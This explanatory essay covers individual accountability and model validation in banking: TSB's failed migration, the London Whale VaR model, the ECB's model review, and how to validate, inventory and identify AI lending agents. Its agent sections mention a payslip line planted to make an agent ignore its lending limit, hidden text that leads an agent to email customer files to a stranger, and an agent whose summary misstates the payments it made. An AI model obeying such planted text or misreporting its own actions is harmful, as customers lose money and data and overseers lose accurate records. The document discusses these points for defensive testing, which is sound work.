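### TSB's failed migration

TSB, a British retail bank with 5.2 million customers, separated from Lloyds Banking Group in 2014 but kept using Lloyds's computer systems. Its next owner, the Spanish bank Sabadell, wanted it to move to a British version of Sabadell's platform. SABIS, Sabadell's technology subsidiary, would build, test and run the new system. Carlos Abarca, TSB's chief information officer, was responsible for the migration and for the relationship with SABIS, whose Spanish company he had led. The bank's risk register listed him as the named owner of the risk that the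 migration would cause "operational instability".

According to the PRA's *Final Notice* (2023) to Abarca, TSB planned to migrate in November 2017 but fell behind and postponed, a decision in which Abarca played a leading part. The new plan soon fell behind too. TSB had already moved a few services, including its mobile app and cash machines, and had trouble with each of them. SABIS relied on 85 other suppliers, with which TSB had no direct contracts. In October 2017 a report to the board warned that TSB still did not understand the risks in this supply chain.

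On 4 April 2018 SABIS asked its four most critical suppliers to confirm that they were ready. Three answered by the next day, and SABIS wrote to Abarca that it was confident and that "we feel comfortable" about the tests that remained. The fourth supplier answered on 10 April, the day the board met to decide whether to give up its fallback arrangement with Lloyds. All but one of these assurances mentioned unfinished tests or tasks. SABIS finished the tests mentioned in its own letter on 17 April, but Abarca did not ask for an updated letter. That day he told the board, in one paragraph, that SABIS was prepared and that its confirmation "can be relied upon". The board's 972-page file on the migration did not include the letter.

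TSB switched systems over the weekend of 20 to 22 April 2018. The data transferred intact, but online, mobile and telephone banking failed, as did branch technology. Returning to the Lloyds platform was practically impossible. The disruption affected all 550 branches and 1.9 million customers, and TSB did not return to normal until December. It paid customers £32.7 million in redress, according to the PRA. In December 2022 the FCA fined the bank £29.75 million and the PRA fined it £18.9 million, a total of £48.65 million, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *First SMCR fine imposed for failed IT migration in 2018* (2023).

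The PRA fined Abarca in April 2023, five years after the migration. It took 15% of his annual income of about £777,000, which gave £116,600, and reduced this by 30% to £81,620 because he settled early. It did not find that he had been dishonest or reckless. In the PRA's view he had failed to do three things:

- have TSB formally reassess SABIS's abilities after the early moves went wrong
- obtain enough evidence that SABIS and its critical suppliers were ready, and that SABIS was controlling those suppliers properly
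- question SABIS's letter before relying on it in his assurance to the board

The PRA fined Abarca for accepting a supplier's expectations as if they were results, not for the faults in configuration, capacity and coding that immediately caused the breakdown. SABIS was contractually responsible to TSB for its subcontractors' work, but the PRA held that a manager "cannot outsource" his own responsibilities, even to a company in the same group. Without inspecting the code, Abarca could have asked which tests SABIS had completed, whether it had checked its suppliers' claims, and what was still outstanding.

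The same questions apply to a bank that buys an AI agent. The seller may have built it on another company's model and run it on a third company's servers. If the seller says the agent is safe for lending, its owner at the bank needs to know who tested it, which version they tested and what kinds of loans they used. She has to ask again when the underlying model changes, because the seller's earlier claim was about a different system.

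The TSB case is discouraging for the view that accountability prevents failures. Abarca had a written statement of responsibilities for more than two years before the migration, and TSB had risk staff, internal auditors and outside consultants who produced over 40 reports. We can't tell from one failure how many others the regime prevented, but this one shows that a named, senior and well-paid owner may still accept a reassuring letter when a project is late and everyone wants to finish.

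### When the nearest person takes the blame

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, has argued that blame for automated systems often falls on the wrong people. In what she calls a "moral crumple zone", a human operator takes the blame for a system he could barely control. This protects the system and the companies behind it, as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. For example, a loan officer might have to approve 300 of a lending agent's offers a day, with about a minute and a half for each. If a bad offer gets through, the records will show that he approved it, and the bank can discipline him without changing the agent or the workload.

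One reply is to give ownership to someone with the authority to change those conditions. Abarca does not fit Elish's description well. He had helped to postpone the migration once and could have demanded more evidence, and TSB's fine was about 600 times his. If the PRA had fined a technician who carried out the switch that weekend, the objection would have been much stronger. But even a senior owner may lack control. The head of home lending, for example, may be unable to inspect the agent's model or stop it quickly, and would then be blamed for failures they had little control over. If nobody at the bank has enough control to answer fairly for an agent, that is a reason to restrict the agent or not to use it.

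### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that we normally hold people responsible for a machine only if they can predict and control what it does. A machine that learns from experience may act in ways that neither its maker nor its operator could have foreseen. It would be unfair to blame them for those acts, and it makes no sense to blame the machine, so no one is responsible. If Matthias is right, a bank that names an owner for such a machine formally assigns responsibility to someone who can't fairly be blamed for those acts.

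The argument is persuasive about individual acts, but an owner can still answer for the authority she let the agent have. Suppose the lending agent invents a discount no one had imagined and offers it to 200 customers. Its owner did not choose that act and may not have been able to predict it. But she could foresee that an agent with authority over prices would sometimes set bad ones, and she decided, or agreed, to let it set them without a limit. The duty of reasonable steps likewise requires a manager to act on known kinds of risk, but not to predict the particular failure.

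This reply narrows the gap but doesn't close it, because an owner might take every reasonable precaution and the agent might still do serious harm. Nobody would then deserve blame, though the bank could still compensate the customers, as TSB did. Regulators could judge Abarca against what a competent chief information officer would have done, because banks have long experience of large IT projects. Banks have much less experience of agents, and until there is an accepted standard of care, owners will struggle to know in advance which precautions count as reasonable.

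### Defensive managers and scapegoats

Fear of blame can make people protect themselves instead of their customers. When the regime began, Business Recorder's *Bankers jostle to be junior as UK accountability rules kick in* described bankers who avoided senior posts or played down their own importance. Some interviewees in Hickman and Brener's *Accountability in UK Financial Services* (2024) said that managers "lawyer up" and avoid risk in a "cover your back" culture. Non-executive directors, who oversee a bank without running it, have worried that colleagues will shift blame onto them, according to the Risk Coalition's *Enforcement of individual accountability in UK banking*. A defensive owner of an AI agent might demand a human signature on every action. This would protect the owner but create the kind of overloaded loan officer that Elish's argument is about.

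The fears about recruitment seem to have been exaggerated. Hickman and Brener's interviewees generally thought the regime had done little to keep people out of senior jobs, and the PRA reported that the early nervousness had faded. In Australia, *Banking anti-misconduct rules bring bosses into line* (Canestrari-Soh, 2021) found burdensome paperwork but little sign of excessive fear. Such rules are also meant to make bankers somewhat more cautious, since the old complaint was that they took too many risks with other people's money.

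The complaint about paperwork is more serious. Interviewees praised the regime for better records, but a record made for self-protection may leave out the most important fact. TSB's board had 972 pages but no copy of the letter on which its main supplier's readiness depended. A bank can make scapegoating harder by writing down in advance what the owner controls, what she has asked for and who refused it. If she requested a spending limit for the agent and an executive rejected it, the executive should answer for the result.

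### Oversight as an excuse

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, objects to rules that permit a flawed algorithm on condition that a human oversees it. Such rules assume that people can spot the algorithm's mistakes, and research on automation bias gives good reason to doubt that. The human's presence then makes the system look safer than it is, so an agency can adopt software that it could not otherwise have justified. Tech Policy Press' *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* similarly warns that oversight can turn into "procedural theater". A bank could easily make the same mistake with named owners. For example, its risk committee might hesitate over an agent that will release money unsupervised, then approve it once someone proposes the head of home lending as its owner, even though the agent is no safer.

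Supporters of named ownership can answer that Green mainly criticises reliance on people who review an algorithm's individual decisions. An owner answers for whether the bank should use the system at all, and can refuse or withdraw it. Green also wants institutions to justify an algorithm before they adopt it and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and a bank could make both the owner's job. She might, for example, put 100 loan files with known errors through the agent and count how many its human reviewers catch. If they catch 40, she cannot honestly present their review as a safeguard against the other 60. This answer fails if the bank appoints an owner only after deciding to deploy the agent, because her name then makes a decision she had no power over look more respectable.

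## Independent validation, in banks and for agents

An owner is badly placed to find the faults in her own system. She chose or agreed to it, her department relies on it, and she may share the assumptions of the people who built it. Banks therefore have someone else validate their important models. The best-documented failure of validation happened at JPMorgan Chase in 2012, where reviewers noticed serious weaknesses in a model and approved it anyway. The bank lost about $6 billion on the trades whose risk the model measured. AI agents need independent validation too, but the tests have to cover an agent's actions as well as its estimates.

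### Three checks on one credit model

The April 2026 guidance from the Federal Reserve and the other agencies divides validation into three parts: conceptual soundness, outcomes analysis and ongoing monitoring. Suppose a validator is examining the model that estimates whether a personal-loan applicant will default. Analysts built it from the bank's records of 50,000 past loans.

She begins with conceptual soundness, which concerns the model's design, including its data, assumptions and method, and the judgments behind them. She finds that the analysts left out 2,000 loans because the files didn't record the borrower's income. Of those borrowers, 9% had defaulted, compared with 4% of the 48,000 the analysts kept. The default rate across all 50,000 was therefore 4.2%, so the model's estimates are slightly low on average. A bigger problem is that the analysts had no evidence about applicants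 without a recorded income, and the lending department will keep seeing such applicants. She can discover all this before the bank uses the model to make any loans.

Outcomes analysis compares the estimates with what happened. Suppose the bank makes 10,000 loans using the model and counts the defaults a year later.

| Risk band | Loans | Estimated default rate | Expected defaults | Actual defaults |
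|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 4,000 | 1% | 40 | 44 |
| Middle | 4,000 | 4% | 160 | 170 |
| High | 2,000 | 10% | 200 | 296 |

The model ranks the three bands correctly, and luck could easily explain the small gaps in the first two. In the high band, there were 96 more defaults than predicted. If borrowers default independently, the standard deviation of the number of defaults there is √(2,000 × 0.1 × 0.9), or about 13, so the excess is more than seven standard deviations. But a recession makes many people default at once, so the validator should also check whether unemployment rose that year. If it didn't, the model is wrong about risky borrowers. At a loss of $10,000 per default, the error in that band cost the bank $960,000.

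Ongoing monitoring looks for changes after the bank starts using the model. Suppose the bank begins to accept applications through a broker, and the self-employed share of its borrowers rises from 5% to 20% in six months. Few of the new borrowers would have had time to default, so comparing the model's predictions with outcomes would show nothing yet. But if the bank had decided in advance to re-examine the model once the share passed 10%, it would catch the change within a few months.

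The agencies let banks adapt these checks. When a model's design is too opaque to judge against theory, a validator may measure which inputs drive its estimates, or compare it with another model. Banks normally validate a model before using it, but a bank with an urgent need may use it first if it tells the people concerned about the model's limitations and adds controls, such as a cap on its use. The agencies warn that a good deal of risk can remain even after rigorous validation.

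### Effective challenge

The validator's finding about the high-risk band has little effect if the lending department can ignore it. Supervisors therefore ask for effective challenge, which the Federal Reserve defines as critical analysis by objective experts who evaluate a model's risk and bring about appropriate changes. These experts need the knowledge to criticize the model, "sufficient independence to maintain objectivity", and enough standing in the bank to get it changed. The validator must understand the statistics and must not earn a bonus on loan volume. If the head of lending refuses to correct the estimates, the validator must be able to get the bank to stop using them.

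The agencies add that the quality of validation depends on the rigor and effectiveness of the review "rather than on organizational structure". A bank with only three statisticians can have them check one another's work, and a large bank gains nothing from a separate department that approves everything. But structure also affects who sets the validator's pay and who can overrule her. If two statisticians take turns reviewing each other's models, each has a reason to be lenient. The agencies recognize that developers and validators can have conflicting incentives, but they give no test for how much independence is sufficient. JPMorgan had a separate review group, but its experience shows that separation guarantees little when traders can put pressure on the reviewers.

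### The London Whale

JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office invested about $350 billion, the amount by which customers' deposits exceeded the bank's loans. From 2007, its team in London also traded credit default swap indices. A credit default swap resembles insurance on a bond. The buyer pays a regular fee, and the seller pays out if the borrower defaults. An index combines many of these contracts. *A whale in shallow waters* (Valérian, 2017) recounts that the bank set up the trading to hedge its loans, but that the team increasingly sought large gains from bankruptcies. The team made more than $1 billion in 2009, the year General Motors failed, and about $400 million when American Airlines filed for bankruptcy in November 2011. The face value of the debt behind its contracts grew from $4 billion to $51 billion during 2011.

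In December 2011 senior managers wanted to reduce the portfolio's risk, partly because new rules would require more capital for it. The traders replied that getting rid of 35% of it might cost as much as $516 million. JPMorgan was the largest of a few banks that held nearly the whole market, so it could not sell quickly without driving prices against itself. (Journalists later nicknamed one of the traders the London Whale because his positions were so big.) The traders instead tried to balance their old positions with new, opposite ones, which made the portfolio even larger.

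JPMorgan limited such trading with value at risk (VaR), an estimate of how much a portfolio might lose over a set period at a chosen level of confidence. The bank calculated it for one day at 95% confidence, so it expected a loss bigger than the VaR on about five trading days in every 100. The investment office had a VaR limit of $95 million, and the whole bank had one of $125 million. On 16 January 2012, the new trades pushed both over their limits, and the bank stayed over for four days.

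A new VaR model was already on its way. According to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), its main author was Patrick Hagan, the investment office's senior quantitative analyst. Hagan had a doctorate in applied mathematics but had never designed a VaR model. He built this one in about two months at the request of his supervisor, Javier Martin-Artajo, who oversaw the traders, and said he felt rushed. JPMorgan told the subcommittee that it was somewhat unusual for an employee of a business unit to design the unit's risk model, though bank policy allowed it.

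The traders had a respectable argument for replacing the old model. Hagan said that the bank's losses had not exceeded its VaR on any day in the previous year, although the model implied that they would on about one day in 20. That is a form of outcomes analysis, and it suggests that the old model overstated risk. But a quiet year is a poor guide to a portfolio that had grown more than twelvefold. The traders also had the less respectable motive of reducing the investment office's capital requirement. In December, Martin-Artajo had sent Ina Drew, the head of the office, a plan to cut $13 billion from the figure that determined that requirement. He expected model changes to provide $7 billion of that, including $500 million from VaR.

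The new model became urgent once the bank exceeded its limit. On 23 January the chief executive, Jamie Dimon, and the chief risk officer, John Hogan, agreed by email to raise the bank's limit to $140 million until the end of the month. They had been told in the request that the new model would cut the investment office's VaR by 44%. The same day, Martin-Artajo told Hagan to "keep the pressure on our friends in Model Validation". The JPMorgan task force that investigated the losses later found some evidence that the reviewers had hurried because of this pressure and may have become more willing to overlook the model's operational flaws.

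The bank's Model Review Group approved the model on 30 January. The reviewers had noticed that Hagan calculated VaR by hand on a series of spreadsheets, a process they described as "error prone". They also found a problem with prices. *The Importance of Excel* (Kwak, 2013) explains that the model kept the price of some rarely traded positions the same from day to day, which made those positions look safer than they were. The group asked for plans to fix the problems but set no deadlines, and the investment office never completed the work. The reviewers did only limited tests against past results and didn't compare the new model's figures with the old one's, although the bank normally ran two models side by side for several months.

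For 27 January, the first day it covered, the new model gave a VaR of $66 million, compared with $132 million under the old one. When Senate investigators told Hagan about the drop a year later, he was very surprised. Someone had recommended lowering the investment office's limit to $70 million to match the new model, but the bank left it at $95 million. This left the traders room to buy more, and by the end of March the portfolio had reached $157 billion. According to the subcommittee, the new model put VaR at $68 million on 6 April, while the old one would have put it at $192 million.

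Drew had stopped the trading on 23 March, when the portfolio was heading for a first-quarter loss of $719 million. The positions kept losing money, and the total loss eventually reached $6.2 billion. In May JPMorgan went back to the old model. GlobalCapital's *Trust is the first casualty of VaR* reports that the bank restated the investment office's first-quarter VaR from $67 million to $129 million.

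### The error in the spreadsheet

After the losses, JPMorgan's reviewers found a mistake in one of Hagan's formulas. He had meant to measure the change in a rate by subtracting the old rate from the new one and dividing by their average. The spreadsheet divided by their sum instead. Suppose a rate rises from 1.00 to 1.10:

correct: (1.10 − 1.00) ÷ 1.05 = 9.5%

spreadsheet: (1.10 − 1.00) ÷ 2.10 = 4.8%

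The sum of two numbers is twice their average, so the formula halved every change and therefore also halved volatility, which measures how much rates move. The task force concluded that the error probably lowered the VaR. The error may not have caused the whole fall from $132 million to $66 million, because the new model differed from the old one in other ways and had other errors.

Anyone could have found the mistake by checking the result for two rates on a calculator. Kwak argues that people look for errors only when they dislike the result. If the spreadsheet had doubled volatility, the traders would have had to sell, and they would have demanded an explanation. It halved volatility instead, so they could buy more and had no reason to complain. This is a strong argument for giving the check to someone who gains nothing from a low number, and also a reason to test a model hardest when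 its owner is pleased with it.

### The safeguards JPMorgan already had

JPMorgan approved the new model nine months after the US guidance on model risk was issued, and the bank had most of the arrangements the guidance describes. The table compares what the bank normally did, or should have done, with what happened.

| Safeguard | What happened in early 2012 |
|---|---|
| A separate group reviews each VaR model | It found serious problems but approved the model |
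| The bank runs old and new models side by side for months | The reviewers didn't compare the results |
| The business fixes the problems the reviewers find | Nobody set a date or checked, and the office never automated the spreadsheets |
| A unit over its limit cuts its positions or gets a temporary exception | The bank raised the limit and then changed the model |
| A chief risk officer oversees the investment office | The post was vacant in 2011, and the new holder had no earlier risk job at the bank |

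The reviewers knew enough to see that the spreadsheets were dangerous, and they were formally outside the investment office, but they lacked the standing, or perhaps the will, to make the traders wait. If they had withheld approval until Hagan's calculations ran automatically, the investment office would have had to pay for the database that he said it never properly funded. They lost that leverage once they approved the model. Hagan then ran it himself, on some days spending hours typing in data, while reporting to the trading side.

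Accountability for risk was just as weak. When the subcommittee asked who had been the investment office's chief risk officer in 2011, managers gave different answers. Several named Peter Weiland, the office's senior market risk officer, who told investigators that enforcing the limits was not his job. In 2009, after regulators objected that Weiland reported to Drew, the bank moved him under its central risk function. Asked whether this had changed anything in practice, he replied, "Not really." This supports the April 2026 guidance's point about structure, since the bank had redrawn the reporting lines without giving anyone the confidence to challenge the traders.

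Other warnings reached people who could have acted. At the end of February, another of the bank's measures, which estimates the worst loss over a year of severe market stress, put the portfolio's possible loss at $6.3 billion. That was close to the eventual loss, but a risk manager in the investment office dismissed the estimate as "garbage". JPMorgan had also sent the OCC copies of emails about the new VaR model, and the OCC asked no questions at the time. In November 2012, several months after the losses, the OCC called the bank's management of VaR models an "unsafe and unsound banking practice". Examiners must now meet a similar standard before they can act on poor model risk management.

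A stricter review might not have prevented the disaster. An OCC official told the subcommittee that without the rushed approval, the traders would have had to reduce their risk. That is plausible, but the bank's leaders had just raised the limit by email and might have done so again. A sound VaR model would have shown them the breach every day but would not have forced them to act on it.

### What European supervisors found

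One bank's failure might be unusual, but the European Central Bank (ECB), which directly supervises the largest banks in the euro area, provided a broader test. These banks may use their own models to calculate risk-weighted assets, a total that counts risky assets more heavily than safe ones and determines how much capital a bank needs. A model that understates risk therefore lets a bank operate with less capital.

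The ECB's *Targeted Review of Internal Models* (2021) describes 200 on-site investigations at 65 banks. The inspectors made more than 5,800 findings, about 30% of which were of high severity. For mortgages and other loans to households and small firms, 67% of investigations led to at least one severe finding about estimates of the probability of default, and 95% led to at least one about loss given default. In about 60% of the investigations of market risk models, inspectors found serious faults in VaR methods.

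The ECB's corrections raised risk-weighted assets under the investigated models by 12%, or about €275 billion. The banks' main capital ratio, which compares shareholders' capital with risk-weighted assets, fell by 0.71 percentage points on average. According to the ECB (2021), this was because the banks held more risk than they had estimated.

The banks had to validate these models, and supervisors had already approved them. The banks' validators were also often criticized. Every investigation of models for counterparty credit risk, the risk that the other party to a trade fails to pay, produced at least one finding about validation or governance. The ECB also told banks to strengthen their validation teams.

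Some of the 5,800 findings arose because national supervisors had read the same rules differently or because the rules had been unclear, so not every finding was a mistake by a bank. The inspectors also chose the most important credit models, which may be better or worse than the rest. The ECB concluded that banks could go on using internal models if they corrected the problems. The rise in risk-weighted assets is stronger evidence that the models had understated risk, since errors in both directions would have partly cancelled out. However, the rise includes the effect of some model changes that banks had asked for, so it doesn't measure error alone.

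The economists Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig found a similar bias in Germany, where banks moved to internal models at different times after 2007. The default rates that banks estimated for regulators were lower than the actual rates. Loans under the internal models also defaulted more often than loans under the simpler standard rules, yet banks had to hold less capital against them. The banks charged higher interest on those loans, which suggests that they knew about the extra risk and that better statistics alone would not have solved the problem.

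Neither the ECB's findings nor the German study shows how much validation improves models. The German study compares loans under two sets of capital rules, and the ECB looked only at banks with internal models. European rules require validation of all such models, so there was no similar group of banks without validation to compare them with.

A bank could test its validators by planting errors. It might give them ten models, five with a known fault, and count how many faults they find and how many good models they reject. If one of the faults were a formula that divides by a sum instead of an average, the bank would learn whether its reviewers open the spreadsheets. This test measures only whether validators can find faults. JPMorgan's reviewers did find several, so a bank would also have to count how often the business fixed faults on time.

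### Testing an agent's whole task

The April 2026 guidance leaves agents out, but a validator can start from the same three checks. She could examine the lending agent's design, compare its results with what should have happened, and monitor it once it is live. She has to test different things at each stage than she would for a conventional model, because an agent's mistake may be an action that the bank can't undo.

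The validator needs to test complete tasks. Suppose an agent handles a loan in six steps, from reading the application to releasing the money, and performs each one correctly 98% of the time. A validator who tested the steps separately might approve them all. But if errors are independent and the agent never corrects them, it completes the whole task without a mistake only about 89% of the time (0.98⁶). Some faults also appear only when steps combine. For example, the agent might read a payslip accurately and calculate the right loan for that income, but not notice that the payslip belongs to the applicant's brother.

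At the end of each test, the validator should check what changed in the bank's systems, including which contract the agent recorded, how much it paid and to whom. The agent's summary is weak evidence. A validator who graded only the summary would pass an agent that reported ordering a credit report, making an offer and paying the applicant $12,000, even if the bank's records showed no credit report and a payment of $20,000.

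The tests can be faulty too. Yuxuan Zhu and colleagues examined tests for AI agents in 2025 and found that a well-known test of customer-service agents counted empty responses as successes. When the correct response to a request is to change nothing, an agent that does nothing can pass. A bank's tests could easily have this flaw. If 40 of 100 trial applications ought to be refused and the test checks only that no money left the bank, an agent that does nothing would score 40%. The validator can guard against this by running a dummy program that does nothing and checking its score.

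The validator should test the agent's permissions separately. Suppose the agent may lend no more than $20,000. The validator can give it a file that seems to justify $50,000, and another with a line hidden in the payslip that tells the agent to ignore the limit. She should do this in a copy of the bank's systems, where no real money moves. If the larger payment goes through, the limit exists only in the agent's instructions, whereas a limit that the payment system enforces holds even when the agent makes a mistake or an applicant deceives it.

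She should also interrupt the agent in the middle of a task, for example by cutting its connection after it sends a $12,000 payment but before it receives confirmation. When the connection returns, a badly designed agent may assume the payment failed and send another $12,000 without first checking the account. The default model doesn't need this test, because running it twice produces the same estimate.

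### How many trials are enough

An agent may handle the same application differently each time, so one successful run is weak evidence that it is reliable. If it makes a serious error in one run out of every 1,000, a validator who watches 100 runs has about a 90% chance of seeing none (0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90). To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, she needs about 3,000 runs. If she sees no errors in those runs, she could reasonably say that the rate is probably below one in 1,000. A bank that handles 100,000 applications a year might still face up to 100 serious errors.

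She would learn nothing about other kinds of applicant from three thousand runs of one file. Suppose she instead runs 300 different files ten times each on two competing agents, and both get 90% of the runs right. The first handles 270 files correctly every time and fails every time on the other 30, all from self-employed people. The second fails about one run in ten on every kind of file. With a single run per file, the two would have looked about equally good. The bank can send self-employed applicants to a loan officer and use the first agent for everyone else. It can't divide applicants this way for the second agent, which would get all ten runs right on only about 35% of the files (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35).

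Inconsistency can also be unfair, even when no single decision is clearly wrong. If the agent processes the same application ten times and offers $20,000 in seven runs and $12,000 in three, two people with identical finances may get different loans. The validator should report how much the outcomes vary as well as how many are correct.

Nobody has time to read 3,000 runs in detail, which would take 500 hours at ten minutes each. The validator can automate the checks on payments and contracts, but judging whether a letter to an applicant was misleading takes more than a rule. A bank might use a second AI system for that. If both systems run on the same model, the second may miss the same errors as the first, as a colleague from the same team might. The validator should grade a sample by hand, including some runs with known errors, to measure how many of the errors the second system catches.

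### When the vendor changes the model

The bank's analysts decide when to change their default model, but an agent's vendor may replace the underlying AI model without changing its name or the screens that staff use. In its contract, the bank should ask for notice of each new version and the right to keep the old one long enough to test the new one. The vendor's test results are useful, but they come from the developer, which has not tested the agent with this bank's tools and customers.

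To compare versions, the validator needs a fixed set of test files. Suppose the old version made six serious errors and the new one made 18, in 600 runs each. If the two were equally reliable, a gap at least that large would appear only about two times in 100, so she has good reason to object. If the new version had made nine errors, chance could easily explain the difference, and she would need more runs before concluding anything.

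She should keep some of the files secret from the agent's developers and replace those files from time to time. Otherwise the developers may tune the agent to the test, and the answers may be in a newer model's training data.

If a vendor is about to withdraw the old version, the bank can come under the same pressure that JPMorgan's reviewers faced, because the business will want approval before the deadline. The bank can make it easier to refuse approval by limiting what the agent may do in the meantime. The new version could prepare offers for loan officers to approve while the validator finishes her tests, and be allowed to release money only once she is satisfied.

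Permissions can also enforce a validator's conditions. JPMorgan's reviewers asked for repairs without setting a deadline, and nobody checked whether the investment office made them. If a validator approves the lending agent on condition that the vendor fixes a fault by 30 June, the bank can set its payment system to reject the agent's payments from 1 July unless the validator has confirmed the repair. If the repair is not confirmed in time, the owner has to ask for an extension, and someone has to decide whether to grant it.

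## Inventories of models and of agents

A bank can validate a system, or hold someone accountable for it, only if it knows the system exists. Banks therefore keep a model inventory, a list of their models with the purpose, status and limits of each. Lists of AI agents are newer and harder to keep, because an employee can create an agent in an afternoon and that agent may start others. Before a bank can name an owner for each agent, it also has to decide what counts as one agent.

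### What a model inventory records

In the 2011 guidance, which the FDIC (2024) also publishes, the agencies told banks to list models in use, models under development and models they had recently retired. Each entry should describe the products a model serves, how staff use it and any restrictions on that use. It should also give the sources of the model's data, any other models that feed into it, and the dates of past and planned validations. Suppose that part of a bank's inventory looks like this on 1 December 2026:

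| Model | Owner | Main inputs | Next validation due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal-loan default | Head of personal lending | Credit bureau file | March 2027 |
| Mortgage default | Head of home lending | Credit bureau file | June 2026 |
| Credit card default | Head of card lending | Credit bureau file | January 2027 |
| Loan-loss reserve | Finance director | Estimates from the three models above | April 2027 |

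The mortgage model's validation is five months late. If the risk department checks the owners against the staff directory, it may find that the head of card lending left in May and that nobody has replaced her, so the credit card model has no owner.

The inputs column also shows where one error could affect several models. Suppose the credit bureau stops recording one kind of debt, and all three default models now understate losses by 10%. If the true expected losses are $20 million, $30 million and $10 million, the owners see shortfalls of $2 million, $3 million and $1 million, any of which could be mistaken for the effect of a bad year. The shortfalls total $6 million, and the bank's reserve is too small by that amount because the fourth model relies on the other three. A validator who examines one model at a time could easily miss this. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies call it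 aggregate risk, which arises when models depend on one another or share data, assumptions or methods.

### From expectation to common practice

In 2011 the agencies wrote that banks "should maintain" information about their models. They expected one party to keep a list for the whole bank, even if each business line kept its own, and they asked internal auditors to check that the list was accurate and complete. In April 2026 the agencies wrote that keeping such information is "common industry practice". They consider an inventory effective if it holds enough information to understand the risks of models individually and together. They no longer specify what to record or who should keep the list, or ask auditors to check it for gaps.

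A large bank has little reason to scrap an inventory it already uses. The change matters more when a department is slow to report a new model, because risk staff can no longer cite a supervisor's expectation that the list be complete. The new text also leaves out retired models, which can still do damage if their software stays on a server. The trading firm Knight Capital found this in 2012, when code it had stopped using years earlier began to send orders. Footnote 3 excludes agents from even this milder advice, so each bank has to design its own list of agents.

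### Spreadsheets and other unlisted tools

Banks have long struggled to list the tools that employees build for themselves. In 2011 the agencies warned that spreadsheets and small databases of this kind are "particularly prone to model risk". For example, an analyst might paste three years of loan records into a spreadsheet, fit a trend to them and use the result to set a discount. The bank bought and installed nothing, so it has no purchase record to check. The analyst also has a reason not to report the spreadsheet, since a listed model needs documentation and validation.

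The 2026 definition of a model excludes simple arithmetic in spreadsheets, but a spreadsheet can also contain a complex statistical model, as JPMorgan's did in 2012, so somebody has to open the file to check. Software companies sell tools for this search. CIMCON's *What is SR 11-7 Guidance on Model Risk Management?* advertises regular scans for spreadsheets, programs and outside software that might count as models. Such products suggest that banks have trouble finding all their models, but they don't show how many models banks miss.

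Auditors can use a second search to estimate how many models an inventory is missing. Suppose the inventory lists 400 models. The auditors search the bank's files and interview staff without looking at the list, and they find 80 models, of which 60 are on it. The inventory therefore covers about 60/80, or 75%, of the bank's models. That means the bank probably has about 400/0.75, or 533, models, and about 130 are missing from the inventory. This assumes that the auditors are as likely to find an unlisted model as a listed one. Unlisted models are usually harder to find, so the true number is probably higher.

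### What counts as one agent

Suppose a bank runs 30 agents on a single vendor's AI model across five departments: personal lending, home lending, servicing, fraud and complaints. Each agent has its own instructions, tools and permissions, and the software starts a new copy of the agent for every case. If each agent handles 200 cases a day, the software starts 6,000 copies a day. Six of the agents also start three sub-agents per case, for tasks such as reading long documents, which adds 3,600 copies a day. The bank could appoint an owner for the vendor's model, for each of the 30 agents, for each business use, or for each of the 9,600 daily copies.

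An owner of the vendor's model would be useful when the vendor releases a new version that misreads scanned payslips. She would receive the vendor's notice and could warn all five departments. But if someone in servicing lets an agent waive customers' fees, the model stays the same, so she would have no reason to hear about the change. She would also be responsible for the model's use in lending, fraud and complaints, and few people know enough about all three.

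If each configured agent had an owner, someone at the bank would know that the servicing agent can waive fees. These owners could still miss faults that arise between agents. Suppose personal lending passes each application through four agents. One reads the payslips and reports a yearly income of $60,000 as "60,000", and the next treats that figure as monthly. The bank lends far too much, although each agent did what its owner had approved. The 30 owners might also all notice the trouble with scanned payslips and each assume that someone else had called the vendor.

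The head of personal lending would be more likely to catch the income mistake if she owned the whole use, from application to payment, because she would be responsible for the bad loans. But ownership by use works poorly when departments share an agent. If home lending also uses the agent that reads payslips, a change that home lending requests to the agent's output could break personal lending's process. And an agent that an analyst builds for her own convenience would have no owner, because it belongs to no approved use.

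*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) supports tracking each running copy of an agent. It proposes attaching an identifier to each "instance" of a system, which is roughly one user's session with it. Two instances of the same system can behave differently because their users gave them different instructions, an attacker hijacked one of them, or one malfunctioned. If hidden text in a payslip tricks one copy of the lending agent into emailing customer files to a stranger, the bank needs to find and stop that copy. But naming an owner for each copy would be pointless. If the bank divided the 9,600 copies among 30 people, each would own 320 a day, and most would finish before anyone looked at them. A fault in the agent's instructions would also appear as thousands of separate incidents.

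The configured agent is the best unit for the list, because it is the smallest thing whose instructions and permissions a person can sensibly review. The bank can then add the other information to each agent's entry. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026), a proposed framework for managing AI identities, would link every agent's identity to its model version and settings. With these links, the bank could search for the faulty version and find all 30 agents at once. It would still need one person to deal with the vendor and a senior owner for each business process. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends settling such roles in advance, so that accountability does not depend on finding a single decisive actor after something goes wrong.

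The 2011 rule for variations of a model also works for agents. Two agents with identical instructions need separate entries if one can pay out $500 and the other $20,000, because a validator would have to test them differently.

### Copies and sub-agents

Running copies need identifiers even though they don't need individual owners. *A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* (2025) proposes a new identifier for each run of a short-lived agent, even if it lasts only seconds. Each sub-agent also gets an identifier, with a verifiable link to the agent that started it. The bank can then trace a sub-agent's letter to the servicing agent, and from there to that agent's owner.

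Chan and colleagues give an example of why these links matter. A user might tell an AI system to run an influence campaign, and the system might start many other systems, each aimed at one person. An investigator who saw only one of them could miss the scale of the campaign. The same could happen at the bank if one misled copy started 50 sub-agents and each sent out one customer's file.

The links work only if the software that starts the sub-agents records them. If the bank's agent passes a task to another company's agent, the bank's record may end there. The bank should therefore keep the identifier of the copy of its agent that made the request and require the other company to keep its own records.

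An identifier is also useful only if nobody can fake it. An attacker could alter an identifier in transit, forge one, or copy a genuine one onto another system. Chan and colleagues suggest using digital signatures to guard against forgery and technical methods to tie an identifier to a system's output. They recommend limited experiments with identifiers, mainly where AI systems make financial transactions or contact real people, both of which the lending agent does.

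### Giving each agent its own identity

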